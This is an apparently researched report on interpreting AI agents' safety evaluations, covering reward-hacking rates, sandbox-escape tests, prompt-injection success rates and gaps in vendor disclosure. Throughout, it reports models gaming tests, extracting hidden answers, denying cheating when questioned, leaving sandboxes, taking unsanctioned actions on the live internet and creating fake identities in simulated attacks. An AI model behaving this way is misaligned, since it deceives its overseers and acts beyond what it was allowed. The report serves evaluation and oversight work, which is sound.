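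People who run a test sometimes disagree about what counts as a hack. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi quotes Anthropic on a customer service benchmark in which the model helped a customer by finding an unexpected way around a rule against modifications. The benchmark scored this as a failure. Anthropic praised it as creative problem solving, but acknowledged that it could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The model stopped doing it when the testers reworded the policy to rule out any path to a modification. The same behaviour could therefore raise a hack rate, lower a capability score or please a customer, depending on how the rule is worded.

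### Hack rates in Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, includes hack rates for impossible tasks in coding and in computer use. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the card, compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6, both with and without a prompt that tells the model not to hack:

| Tasks and model | Without the warning | With the warning |
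|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding, Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding, Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible computer use, Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Impossible computer use, Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview did better in all four comparisons, but some of the differences may amount to only a few runs. The coding rates are all multiples of 2.5 percent, which is consistent with 40 runs per condition. If there were 40 runs, the gap between 45.0 and 37.5 percent is three runs, which could easily be due to chance.

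Warning Mythos Preview not to cheat nearly halved its rate of reward hacking in coding and cut it by more than two-thirds in computer use. Opus 4.6 hacked more often in computer use after the warning. That increase may also be due to chance, but a buyer can't assume that the warning will work on every model.

Later cards don't necessarily repeat the measurement. The abstract of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card lists reward hacking among the subjects of its alignment assessment, but the Opus 5 card has no section with that title. The nearest headings in its table of contents are "Uncritically reporting flawed results" and "Lazy investigation", both in the part on honesty. These faults are related to reward hacking, but a buyer could not compare results for them with the rates in the table above.

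In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Real tasks should resemble a buyer's work more closely than impossible ones do. But the flags cover more than reward hacking, and a buyer can't tell from the ratio whether the rate fell from 2 percent to 1 percent or from 0.02 percent to 0.01 percent.

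Reward hacking is unlikely to disappear with the next release. Anthropic wrote in a post on its cybersecurity incidents that reward hacking gets harder to reduce in training as models advance, and that it is still difficult to reliably find the most concerning behaviour before release.

### Three results for one model

Cheating also distorts measurements of capability. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. METR defines a task's length as roughly how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the time horizon from how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

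METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness, though its post gives no percentage.

An invented example shows how much the scoring of cheating can affect results. Suppose Sol attempts one long task ten times. It succeeds twice and fails three times without cheating, and it cheats in the other five runs. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 2 out of 10, or 20 percent. If it counts as success, the rate is 7 out of 10, or 70 percent. If METR excludes the five runs with cheating, the rate is 2 out of 5, or 40 percent. The task falls within the model's 50% horizon only if cheating counts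 as success.

With real data from many tasks, METR got these results:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, by the standard method, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting Sol's cheating as success gives a result of nearly seven working weeks. The highest result is about 24 times the lowest.

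Each treatment has a bias. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it never did. Discarding the runs removes likely failures if the model cheats mostly when it is stuck. Discarding runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which explains an upper limit of more than five working years.

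METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art. For a buyer who wants working software, counting cheating as failure makes sense. If a model often cheats, a buyer can't interpret the capability scores in its system card without knowing how the developer counted the runs in which it cheated.

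### When an agent exceeds its authority

An agent can complete a task correctly and still do things it wasn't authorised to do. Suppose the mail assistant can't find an order on the shared drive, comes across a colleague's password in a file there, and uses it to look up the order in the accounts system. The customer gets the right answer, so the agent would get full marks on a test that checks only the answer. To detect the problem, testers have to define what the agent is allowed to do and check the log for actions outside those limits.

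The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts as cheating any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that a model takes to achieve the task's goal, which covers both reward hacking and exceeding its authority. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that in the cybersecurity evaluation results AISI published in July 2026, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often didn't admit it, so testers can't rely on a model's own account of what it did.

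A test later that month had consequences outside the laboratory. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise on simulated networks, with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence of resulting harm. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company gives the number of affected runs for Mythos 5, and the rest follows from AISI's totals:

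| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

The overall rate of 8.2 percent is of little use because it depends on how many runs each model got. The difference between Mythos 5 and Sol is large. If the ten affected runs had been spread at random across these two models' 78 runs, Sol would have had at most one only about 2 percent of the time. This assumes the runs were independent, but AISI found that later agents had discovered and used things an earlier one left online. The other five models had no affected runs, but they averaged only about nine runs each. By the method used earlier for perfect scores, a model with no failures in nine runs could still have a true rate of more than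 a quarter.

AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access, so it was not testing the models as customers get them. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could solve the task only by exceeding its scope. But agents in some other runs exceeded their scope even though they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI notes in its own account that the prompt named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but did not tell the agents how they could use the internet. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

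When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it published results from its own test of whether a model goes beyond its assigned scope when given a difficult or impossible hacking task. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results of 48.2 percent for Sol without production safeguards and 0.0 percent for Astra.

Outside testers saw Astra behave less well. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites independent evaluations in OpenAI's system card in which Astra tried to attack the maintainers of open-source software in simulation and created fake identities. Socket criticises OpenAI for omitting these findings from its launch announcement, which publicised the comparison with Sol.

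OpenAI's score of zero and the outside findings can both be correct, because a model that respects a boundary in one situation may not recognise it in another. OpenAI's card discusses how its alignment tests relate to the model's training. A score of zero is less reassuring if the model was trained on cases similar to those in the tests.

OpenAI's tests in realistic browsing and workplace settings matter more for an office agent than the cyber tests do. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI states that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data, obtain excessive access or circumvent controls. These are failures that the mail assistant could commit.

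### Anthropic's test of tempted agents

In November 2026, Anthropic published Siren, a test that tries to measure a model's willingness to cross a boundary separately from its skill at doing so. It gives a model a routine system administration job inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited files, tools and network access. Each sandbox has a deliberate flaw, and something useful for the job is outside the sandbox. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, Anthropic chose flaws that are easy to find, so that the result would depend on whether the model chose to use them. The instructions may stress urgency or thoroughness but never permit the model to leave, though some jobs can't be finished inside the sandbox.

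Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) explains that Siren counts three things: whether the model looked at or tried to reach anything outside, whether it used the bait, and whether it used the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. The four newest models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) looked outside in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios, but misaligned use occurred in only 0.6 to 1.6 percent. Depending on which outcome counts as breaking out, the same results could be reported as a rate of about a third or about one in a hundred.

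Anthropic had already published figures from a similar test when it released Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox, whether or not some reading of the task might have excused it:

| Model | Used outside material (release test, over 1,800 scenarios) | Misaligned use (Siren, over 1,700 scenarios) |
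|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |

The decline from Mythos 5 to the newest models is far too large to be due to chance, even though Siren's scenarios come from only 26 sandboxes and so are not fully independent. Anthropic attributes part of the decline to training that discourages crossing boundaries, but says the training doesn't fully explain the result for Mythos 5.2.

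The wording of the system prompt also had a large effect. When Anthropic described the sandbox and added six rules, including one to stop and report if the job required access the model lacked, models left the sandbox 68 to 96 percent less often. The newest models then left in about 2 percent of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still left in nearly a quarter, Clubic reports. Giving models a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox, without the rules, reduced departures by 7 to 33 percentage points. Siren ran without Anthropic's product safeguards. Anthropic also used the test to calibrate auto mode, according to its announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026).

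### What the rates predict about ordinary work

Anthropic says that Siren's rates don't estimate how often its models cross boundaries in real use. Testers choose tasks that invite misbehaviour, because a test of ordinary tasks would need a huge number of runs to catch any. To estimate a hack rate for ordinary work from the rate on impossible tasks, a buyer would need to know how often ordinary tasks are impossible as stated. If a model hacks 20 percent of impossible tasks and no others, it hacks one task in 500 at a company where 1 percent of tasks are impossible, and one in 50 where 10 percent are. That share depends on how carefully the company's staff write their requests, so Anthropic can't provide it in a system card.

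Models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. In Siren, the four newest models raised this suspicion in their reasoning in 43 to 67 percent of scenarios, compared with 29 and 36 percent for the two older ones. Anthropic can't tell whether suspicion makes the newer models more careful or whether training produced both the suspicion and the care. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes a similar complaint about the Mythos 5.2 card. The card reports that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts from a behavioural audit, but gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

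In the Siren scenarios, Sonnet 5.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested 67 percent of the time, and its rate of misaligned use was at most 1.6 percent. Even if all the misaligned use occurred in the other 33 percent of scenarios, the rate there would be below 5 percent, well below Mythos 5.1's 12.7 percent. Voiced suspicion alone is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, although a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

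Tests could also overstate the risk. Siren's co-author Oscar O'Rahilly said that in other Anthropic experiments Claude sometimes kept to its limits better when it took a situation to be real, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026). METR, by contrast, worries that if future models show far fewer visible faults, they may have learned to avoid detection.

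Grader error matters most when misbehaviour is rare. Let h be the true hack rate, s the share of hacks that the grader catches, and f the share of honest runs that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is then

s × h + f × (1 − h)

Suppose a grader catches 90 percent of hacks and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest runs. If the true rate of hacking is 40 percent, the reported rate is 37.2 percent, which is close. If the true rate is 1 percent, the reported rate is about 2.9 percent, and most of the flagged runs are honest. A developer can correct for these false flags by having people check the flagged runs, but hacks that the grader missed will stay hidden unless someone also reads a sample of the unflagged runs.

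A test's reported rate can show which of two versions hacks less even if it doesn't match the rate in real use. According to the formula, the version that hacks more often also gets the higher reported rate, provided the grader has the same error rates on both. But the relative difference will look smaller than it is. When the true rate falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the reported rate falls only from about 2.9 to 2.4 percent. The ranking could also be wrong if the newer model's hacks are subtler and the grader catches fewer of them.

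Comparisons also require the same tasks and prompts, since METR believes that harness prompts and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. In the Mythos Preview results for computer use, Mythos Preview's hack rate was a little over half that of Opus 4.6 without a warning, but about an eighth of it with one. A company that switched from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview could expect fewer hacks on such tasks either way, but the size of the reduction would depend partly on its system prompt.

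## What developers publish and leave out

Anthropic and OpenAI at least publish rates of prompt injection and misbehaviour that a buyer can question, while most companies that sell agents publish none. Developers publish least about products that businesses build on another company's model, where the buyer has the most layers to ask about.

### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 agents as they stood at the end of 2025, chosen from 95 candidates. Each had to be a general-purpose product that could carry out a task with little supervision and that customers could use without programming skills. Each also needed a large audience or a major company behind it. Twelve of the 30 are chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, five are browser agents, and 13 are enterprise platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, on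 which companies set up agents for their own workflows.

For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields, on subjects ranging from governance documents to emergency stops and outside testing. Seven of them made the entries, and a second person checked each one. They relied on public information and ran no tests of their own. They recorded only what a company had published about the agent itself, so a system card for the underlying model did not count. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

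Across all 1,350 entries, Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227, or 17 percent. On the eight fields that concern safety, they found none for 135 of 240 entries, or 56 percent. Some of the main counts are:

| What the company has published about the agent | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A bug bounty or a way to report vulnerabilities | 18 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Use of a sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
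| Results of its own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

The four agents with their own system cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One of the paper's case studies counts only two.) All four come from companies that also make the underlying model, and none is an enterprise platform.

Enterprise platforms had the most missing safety information, at 66 percent of entries, compared with 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat applications. Makers of enterprise platforms tend to publish certificates instead, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, which cover how a company manages information security. These are useful evidence about the vendor, but an auditor can confirm that a vendor protects its servers without testing whether a planted instruction makes the agent send out files. HubSpot,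 for instance, lists certifications for its Breeze agents and mentions a penetration test by an outside firm, but doesn't give the test's method or results.

A company with missing information may still have run tests. Enterprise vendors often share reports with customers under confidentiality agreements, and a survey of public documents would miss these. Companies may also have published more since the index closed. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but this shows only that its developer addressed every subject, not how good the results were.

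### Gaps in model cards and system cards

Almost all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the model's documentation is often the only published safety evidence a buyer can find. Documentation for other models is much thinner. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and rated each of 11 categories as detailed, only mentioned or absent. More than 90 percent of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65 percent covered safety evaluation, and about 60 percent bias and out-of-scope uses.

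According to a caption in the paper, safety-critical categories are "often" below 50 percent, but the only such figure in the text is about 20 percent, for interpretability (how well people can understand why a model gives an answer). More often, cards mentioned safety without giving any detail. The 100 cards were also hard to compare because they used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone.

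Mamirov and colleagues then scored the documentation of 50 models with an automated system, in which three language models voted on how complete each item was. Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI reached about 80 percent of the possible points, while most providers stayed below 60 percent. The documentation lost the most points on deceptive behaviour, 148 out of a possible 200 (four per model).

The scores measure coverage, so a developer that documents its results in detail scores well even if those results are very poor. The list of items includes jailbreaks and cyber risk but not prompt injection, tools or permissions, so a developer could get full marks without publishing anything about agents.

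Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue that most system cards concentrate on the model and leave out the controls on the components around it, an omission that matters more once a company puts an agent to work. These controls include access control, isolation, patch levels (which security fixes the software has), logging, how long logs are kept, and limits on how many requests a user can make. In an assistant that searches a company's documents, the risk often depends more on who can read the document index and what each connection can access than on the model. A leak may come from a copy of a document that the software stored for too long.

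They also found few cards that developers keep up to date with failures and fixes. They propose giving each safety hazard a public number, as the software industry does for security flaws, so that a card can list the hazards fixed in each version.

Red Hat staff wrote the paper as an argument, and they don't count how many cards omit each control. Some omissions are unavoidable, since developers can't document access rights in a system that a customer hasn't built yet. But developers run the servers that process their customers' prompts, and they could describe isolation and log retention on those servers.

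### Four developers on prompt injection

In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared what four large developers had published on prompt injection. In the table, a connector is a link that lets a model use another service, such as a mailbox or cloud storage.

| Developer and product | Surfaces tested | Attacks | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Four: tool use, coding, computer use, browser | A benchmark, an adaptive attacker and professional red-teamers | Attack success rates for each surface, including 31.5% of browser attempts without safeguards |
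| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | One: connectors | Known attacks | Robustness score of 0.963 |
| Google, Gemini 3 | None | None | A claim of greater resistance, without a figure |
| Meta, Llama with the LlamaFirewall filters | One public benchmark, AgentDojo, with 97 tasks | The benchmark's own | Attack success of 17.6% without the filters and 1.75% with them |

Meta's result shows how well its filters work on a public benchmark, so it is mainly useful to companies that run a Llama model themselves and add those filters. VentureBeat's comparison does not cover Muse Spark, the Meta model that Anthropic later tested.

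Anthropic has kept up this level of detail. Its Opus 4.8 card had separate sections for each of the four surfaces and for a live bug bounty. In July, Anthropic again reported on coding, computer use and browsing for Opus 5, and on tool use through the Gray Swan benchmark. Without safeguards, the browser figure for Opus 5 was far lower than the 31.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

OpenAI has changed its tests twice since the spring. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) added a test with stronger attacks, aimed at web search and function calling (the model's requests to outside programs). GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on connectors but 0.910 on the new test. In September, OpenAI dropped both tests from the GPT-6 Astra card, saying that recent models had saturated them, meaning they scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. It replaced them with attacks from GPT-Red and the Gray Swan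 benchmark. The new tests are better, but buyers can no longer use the old ones to compare new models with earlier ones.

Buyers can now find outside figures for Google's Gemini 4 in Gray Swan's tracker and for Meta's Muse Spark in Anthropic's tests. VentureBeat attributes the differences in what developers disclose to the lack of an industry standard. The Gray Swan benchmark is the closest thing to a standard so far, but it exists in several versions, and developers choose which of its results to publish.

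### Why 0.963 and 31.5 percent cannot be ranked

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were tested for resistance to hijacking in ways that are too different to compare. Subtracting GPT-5.5's score of 0.963 from 1 gives 3.7 percent, which might lead a buyer to conclude that it is more than eight times as hard to hijack as Opus 4.8, but the results don't establish that.

Anthropic's figure is the share of attempts that succeeded in its browser test, where professional red-teamers had written the attacks and the model had no safeguards. OpenAI's figure comes from a test of connectors, which the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes in only two sentences. OpenAI planted known attacks in the text that tools return to the model. It doesn't report how many attacks it used, how many times it tried each one, or whether any filters were on.

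The blogger thezvi thought the earlier GPT-5.4's score of 99.8 percent on the same test was far too high for a realistic test. OpenAI's later results support this view. GPT-5.4 scored 99.8 percent on connectors but only 69.7 percent on the search and function-calling test, where the attacks have largely the same format but are stronger. If these scores are the shares of attacks that the model resisted, its failure rate rose from 0.2 percent to 30.3 percent when the attacks and tools changed. That is almost as high as Anthropic's 31.5 percent, so differences between the tests could explain the whole gap between the two companies' figures.

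Even the 0.963 is uncertain. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists GPT-5.5 at 1.000 on connectors. It notes that figures for older models come from recent versions and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. A buyer can't tell from this whether OpenAI improved the model, changed the test or got a different result on a second run.

A fair comparison needs the same attacks and counting method. When Anthropic ran the Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 4.8 was much harder to break than Sol, the successor to GPT-5.5, which is the opposite of the order the subtraction suggests. This doesn't prove the same about GPT-5.5, which is a different model, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. But OpenAI's own result for Sol, on a larger set of attacks, was even worse than Anthropic's result for it.

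The surface tested also matters. OpenAI's connector test is closer than Anthropic's browser test to the job of the mail assistant, which reads a mailbox and a shared drive. A well-described connector test with strong attacks would be more useful to the assistant's owner than either company's figure.

### The cost of publishing a bad result

Among the main attack success rates that VentureBeat compared, Anthropic's 31.5 percent was the highest, well above Meta's 17.6 percent without filters. Google had published no figure. VentureBeat considers Anthropic's figure the most solid evidence in the comparison, although in a headline or a purchasing spreadsheet it could easily pass for the worst result. Anthropic also acknowledged that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in coding, while OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's fall from 0.998 to 0.963 without comment.

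If buyers reject whichever agent has the higher published attack success rate, a developer does best by running an easier test or publishing nothing. Buyers can avoid rewarding this by treating a missing figure as an unknown risk, and therefore as worse than a moderately bad figure from a hard test. But openness is not in itself a sign of safety, and an agent that attackers can hijack in 31.5 percent of attempts is a serious risk to anyone who runs it without safeguards, even if the developer reports that figure.

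Developers also have reasons for leaving things out. They can't test every customer's configuration, since twenty optional tools alone allow more than a million combinations, before counting system prompts and connected data. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent on an enterprise platform as a joint product, where the platform provider can't foresee every use and the business using it can't inspect the model.

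This is a good reason not to expect a score for each customer, but developers can still test a few typical set-ups. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports how often its models caused unintended outcomes on deliberately difficult tasks in simulated workplace applications, both with and without a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0 percent of cases without the policy and 7.4 percent with it. For Astra, the rates were 6.8 and 4.3 percent. A company that uses Sol can see from these figures that the policy makes a large difference, even though its own software wasn't part of the test.

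Another objection to disclosure is that it helps attackers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues accept that too much detail could do so. They recommend publishing the system's design, the test methods and the general hazards, while sharing attack prompts, filter thresholds and ways around the filters only with trusted parties. Under this rule, developers could publish attack success rates for every surface. Attackers could use these rates to find the weakest surface, but they can also find it by trying attacks themselves, while most buyers have no red team to run such tests.

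Sidhpurwala and colleagues also mention legal risk, since a customer's lawyer might present a documented weakness as proof of negligence. Detailed cards also take money and staff time to maintain. These pressures help explain why voluntary disclosure is uneven, and why Staufer and colleagues suggest that governments may need to require it.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. For each new model, they must publish the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all this satisfies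 the requirement. Developers may withhold details to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, among other reasons, but they must explain why.

The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Harm caused by agents can count, because the definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But if the mail assistant forwards a month's contracts to a stranger, the damage is far below the threshold. The law doesn't require the model's developer to publish how often such leaks occurred in tests, and it imposes no duties on the company that uses the assistant.

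The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to meeting a customer's needs. Signing it is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under its transparency chapter, signatories keep a standard form on each model and pass parts of it to companies that build the model into their own products. Those parts include acceptable uses, the kinds of system the model suits and how to integrate it, but the form has no field for attack success rates. The vendor of the mail assistant's harness could ask for those parts, while a company that buys the finished assistant would depend on the vendor to pass them on.

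The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models. Signatories assess four kinds of large-scale risk: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They send a full report to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only if needed to assess or reduce those risks.

Neither the California law nor the code requires anyone to publish tests of an agent as a particular customer has configured it. The California law also applies only to companies that train the largest models. Of the groups in the AI Agent Index, enterprise platforms have the largest gaps in their safety documentation, but the law doesn't cover most of them because they rely on other companies' models.

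## Why a model's score does not carry over to a deployed agent

A buyer who can't find a test of the agent itself will be tempted to use the model's score instead. That score covers only part of the risk. For attacks by outsiders, the whole calculation has four factors:

expected harm = attacks met × share the model follows × share of the resulting actions that get through × average damage

For the mail assistant, the factors to multiply are the number of emails with planted instructions that arrive in a year, the share of those instructions that the model tries to carry out, the share of those attempts that no filter, rule or employee stops, and the company's loss each time one gets through. If attacks differ widely, the company should multiply the factors separately for each kind and add the results, because an instruction that leaks contracts may be rarer than one that produces a silly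 reply but cause a larger loss.

A developer who tests the model alone estimates only the second factor. Testing it with safeguards on covers the second and third together, but only for those safeguards. The testers fix the other two factors. In Anthropic's browser test, the agent always saw the attack, and the attack success rate counts an attack that does minor harm the same as a ruinous one. Two companies can therefore use the same model and face very different risks. For example, one company's assistant might read mail from anyone and be able to open every contract, while the other's handles known customers and sees only a price list.

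The formula also applies to unauthorised actions when there is no attacker. The first factor is then the number of situations that could lead the agent to exceed its authority.

### What safeguards leave over

In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that 31.5 percent of browser attacks succeeded without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. Dividing 0.5 by 31.5 shows that about 1.6 percent of the successful attacks remained. A buyer might hope to apply this share elsewhere, but the same card has results that rule this out. All of them are for models with extended thinking:

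| Test and model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, with safeguards | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Browser, Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 4.2% | 11% |
| Browser, Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.4% | 41% |
| Browser, Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 23.6% | 47% |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 30% |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 72% |

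If the 1.6 percent applied to computer use, attacks on Opus 4.8 would succeed in about 0.11 percent of attempts, but the measured rate was about 45 times higher.

Even for Opus 4.8 in the browser, the share depends on which safeguards are running. With auto mode, 0.08 percent of attempts succeeded, which is about a quarter of one percent of the original successes. The 1.6 percent is also imprecise because it is based on only about six successful attempts.

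One possible reason for the variation is that the probes, which Anthropic describes as lightweight detectors trained on the model's internal representations, work better for some models than for others. Another is that attacks disguised well enough to get past a robust model also tend to get past the filters. That would fit Mythos Preview, where few attacks succeeded without the filters but a large share of those still succeeded with them. It doesn't explain Sonnet 4.6, which had a high rate of successful attacks before the filters were added and still let a large share through afterward.

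The share of successful attacks that remains after safeguards are improved is sometimes fairly stable across models. In an older browser test by Anthropic, its improved safeguards left between 14 and 20 percent of successful attacks on each of four models. A buyer could reasonably guess that a fifth, similar model would have fallen in the same range in that test. The same guess would be much harder to justify for a mail assistant with different tools and another company's filters.

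### The tested and the purchased configuration

Any of six parts can differ between the agent that a developer tested and the one that a company buys:

| Part | In the tests | In the purchased agent |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Chosen by the tester, such as Claude Code's standard prompt in Anthropic's test of malicious coding requests | Written by the vendor or the buyer |
| Tools | Those that the scenario needs | A mailbox, a shared drive and whatever staff connect later |
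| Permissions | Those of the test environment | Those of a real account, perhaps with access to far more than the task needs |
| Memory | Little or none in a short scenario | Possibly notes from months of earlier tasks |
| Safeguards | None, probes or auto mode | Whatever the product, the vendor and the buyer supply |
| Model version | The release named in the card, and sometimes earlier snapshots | Whichever version the vendor currently uses |

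An agent's permissions mainly affect how much damage an attack can do. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the same injection may do little in a tightly sandboxed agent with narrow permissions, but could lead to data theft or unauthorised system changes in one with broad access to files and stored credentials. Both agents would have the same attack success rate.

Memory can affect every factor. An agent may save an attacker's instruction from an email in its notes and read it again in later tasks. If the company's filter checks only incoming mail, it has one chance to catch the instruction, but the model may read it many times. A single-turn scenario can't show this repeated exposure.

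The model itself may change from one request to the next. When certain Anthropic classifiers flag a request to Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 card that this combination was slightly less aligned than Opus 5 alone on some measures, but believes it is safer overall because Opus 4.8 is less capable. Anthropic also plans to add tests of models that direct other agents, a gap identified in a review of the card's draft. A buyer whose agent delegates work to other agents can't assume the existing alignment results apply to it.

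Mavračić argues in *Policy Cards* (2025) that system cards describe how developers built and tested a system, and that two agents with the same model will behave differently under different operating rules. System cards were never meant to set those rules for a particular company's agent. He proposes giving each deployed agent a machine-readable file that lists which actions the agent may take, which it may not, which need a person's approval, and what the log must record as evidence. For the mail assistant, one rule might block attachments to any address outside the customer database. A buyer could learn from the file which configuration to test, but a rule only limits the agent if the harness enforces it.

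### Which safeguards come with Claude

Anthropic's own products have more protection than a Claude model that programmers build into their own software through the API. Claude Cowork always runs with probes, and auto mode is available in every product that uses Anthropic's connectors for the Chrome browser. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude in Chrome also blocks some categories of website, asks before opening financial sites, and asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, such as downloading a file. An administrator can restrict the agent to a list of approved sites.

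The same help page reports that, in internal tests, the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 with these protections was below 0.08 percent. Anthropic still strongly advises customers not to use Claude in Chrome to handle contracts or to access work accounts with sensitive company data. It also says customers remain responsible for everything the agent does in the browser on their behalf. The warning is consistent with the low rate because even a rare successful attack can do serious harm when the account holds sensitive data.

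Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes a narrower protection on the API. When a programmer uses Anthropic's tool for operating a desktop, classifiers scan what the tool returns, such as screenshots. If they detect a possible injection, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Customers can ask Anthropic to turn this off, and the company says it may not suit some uses, such as agents that run without a human in the loop. Nobody is watching those agents for a successful attack, so a buyer has reason to ask the vendor whether the scan is still on.

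The promise covers only the computer use tool. The mail assistant reads a mailbox through its own tools, so its vendor shouldn't assume that Anthropic scans those results too. Without such a scan, the figures for the model without safeguards are a closer match for the assistant.

Anthropic describes the results of a bug bounty against Opus 4.8, tested without probes or protections in the harness, as a lower bound on the robustness of deployed systems. This is reasonable for Anthropic's own products, which add protections to the model. But it isn't guaranteed to hold for other vendors' products, because a vendor can also add weaknesses, such as a memory that stores an attacker's text.

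### The same models in other settings

Two security companies have published results showing how much a model's attack success rate depends on the test. Both sell protection for AI systems, so they benefit when models look vulnerable.

Cisco tested 15 models from five developers with single prompts and with whole conversations, in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request or split it into harmless-looking parts. The trade publication SC Media reports these success rates, among others:

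| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
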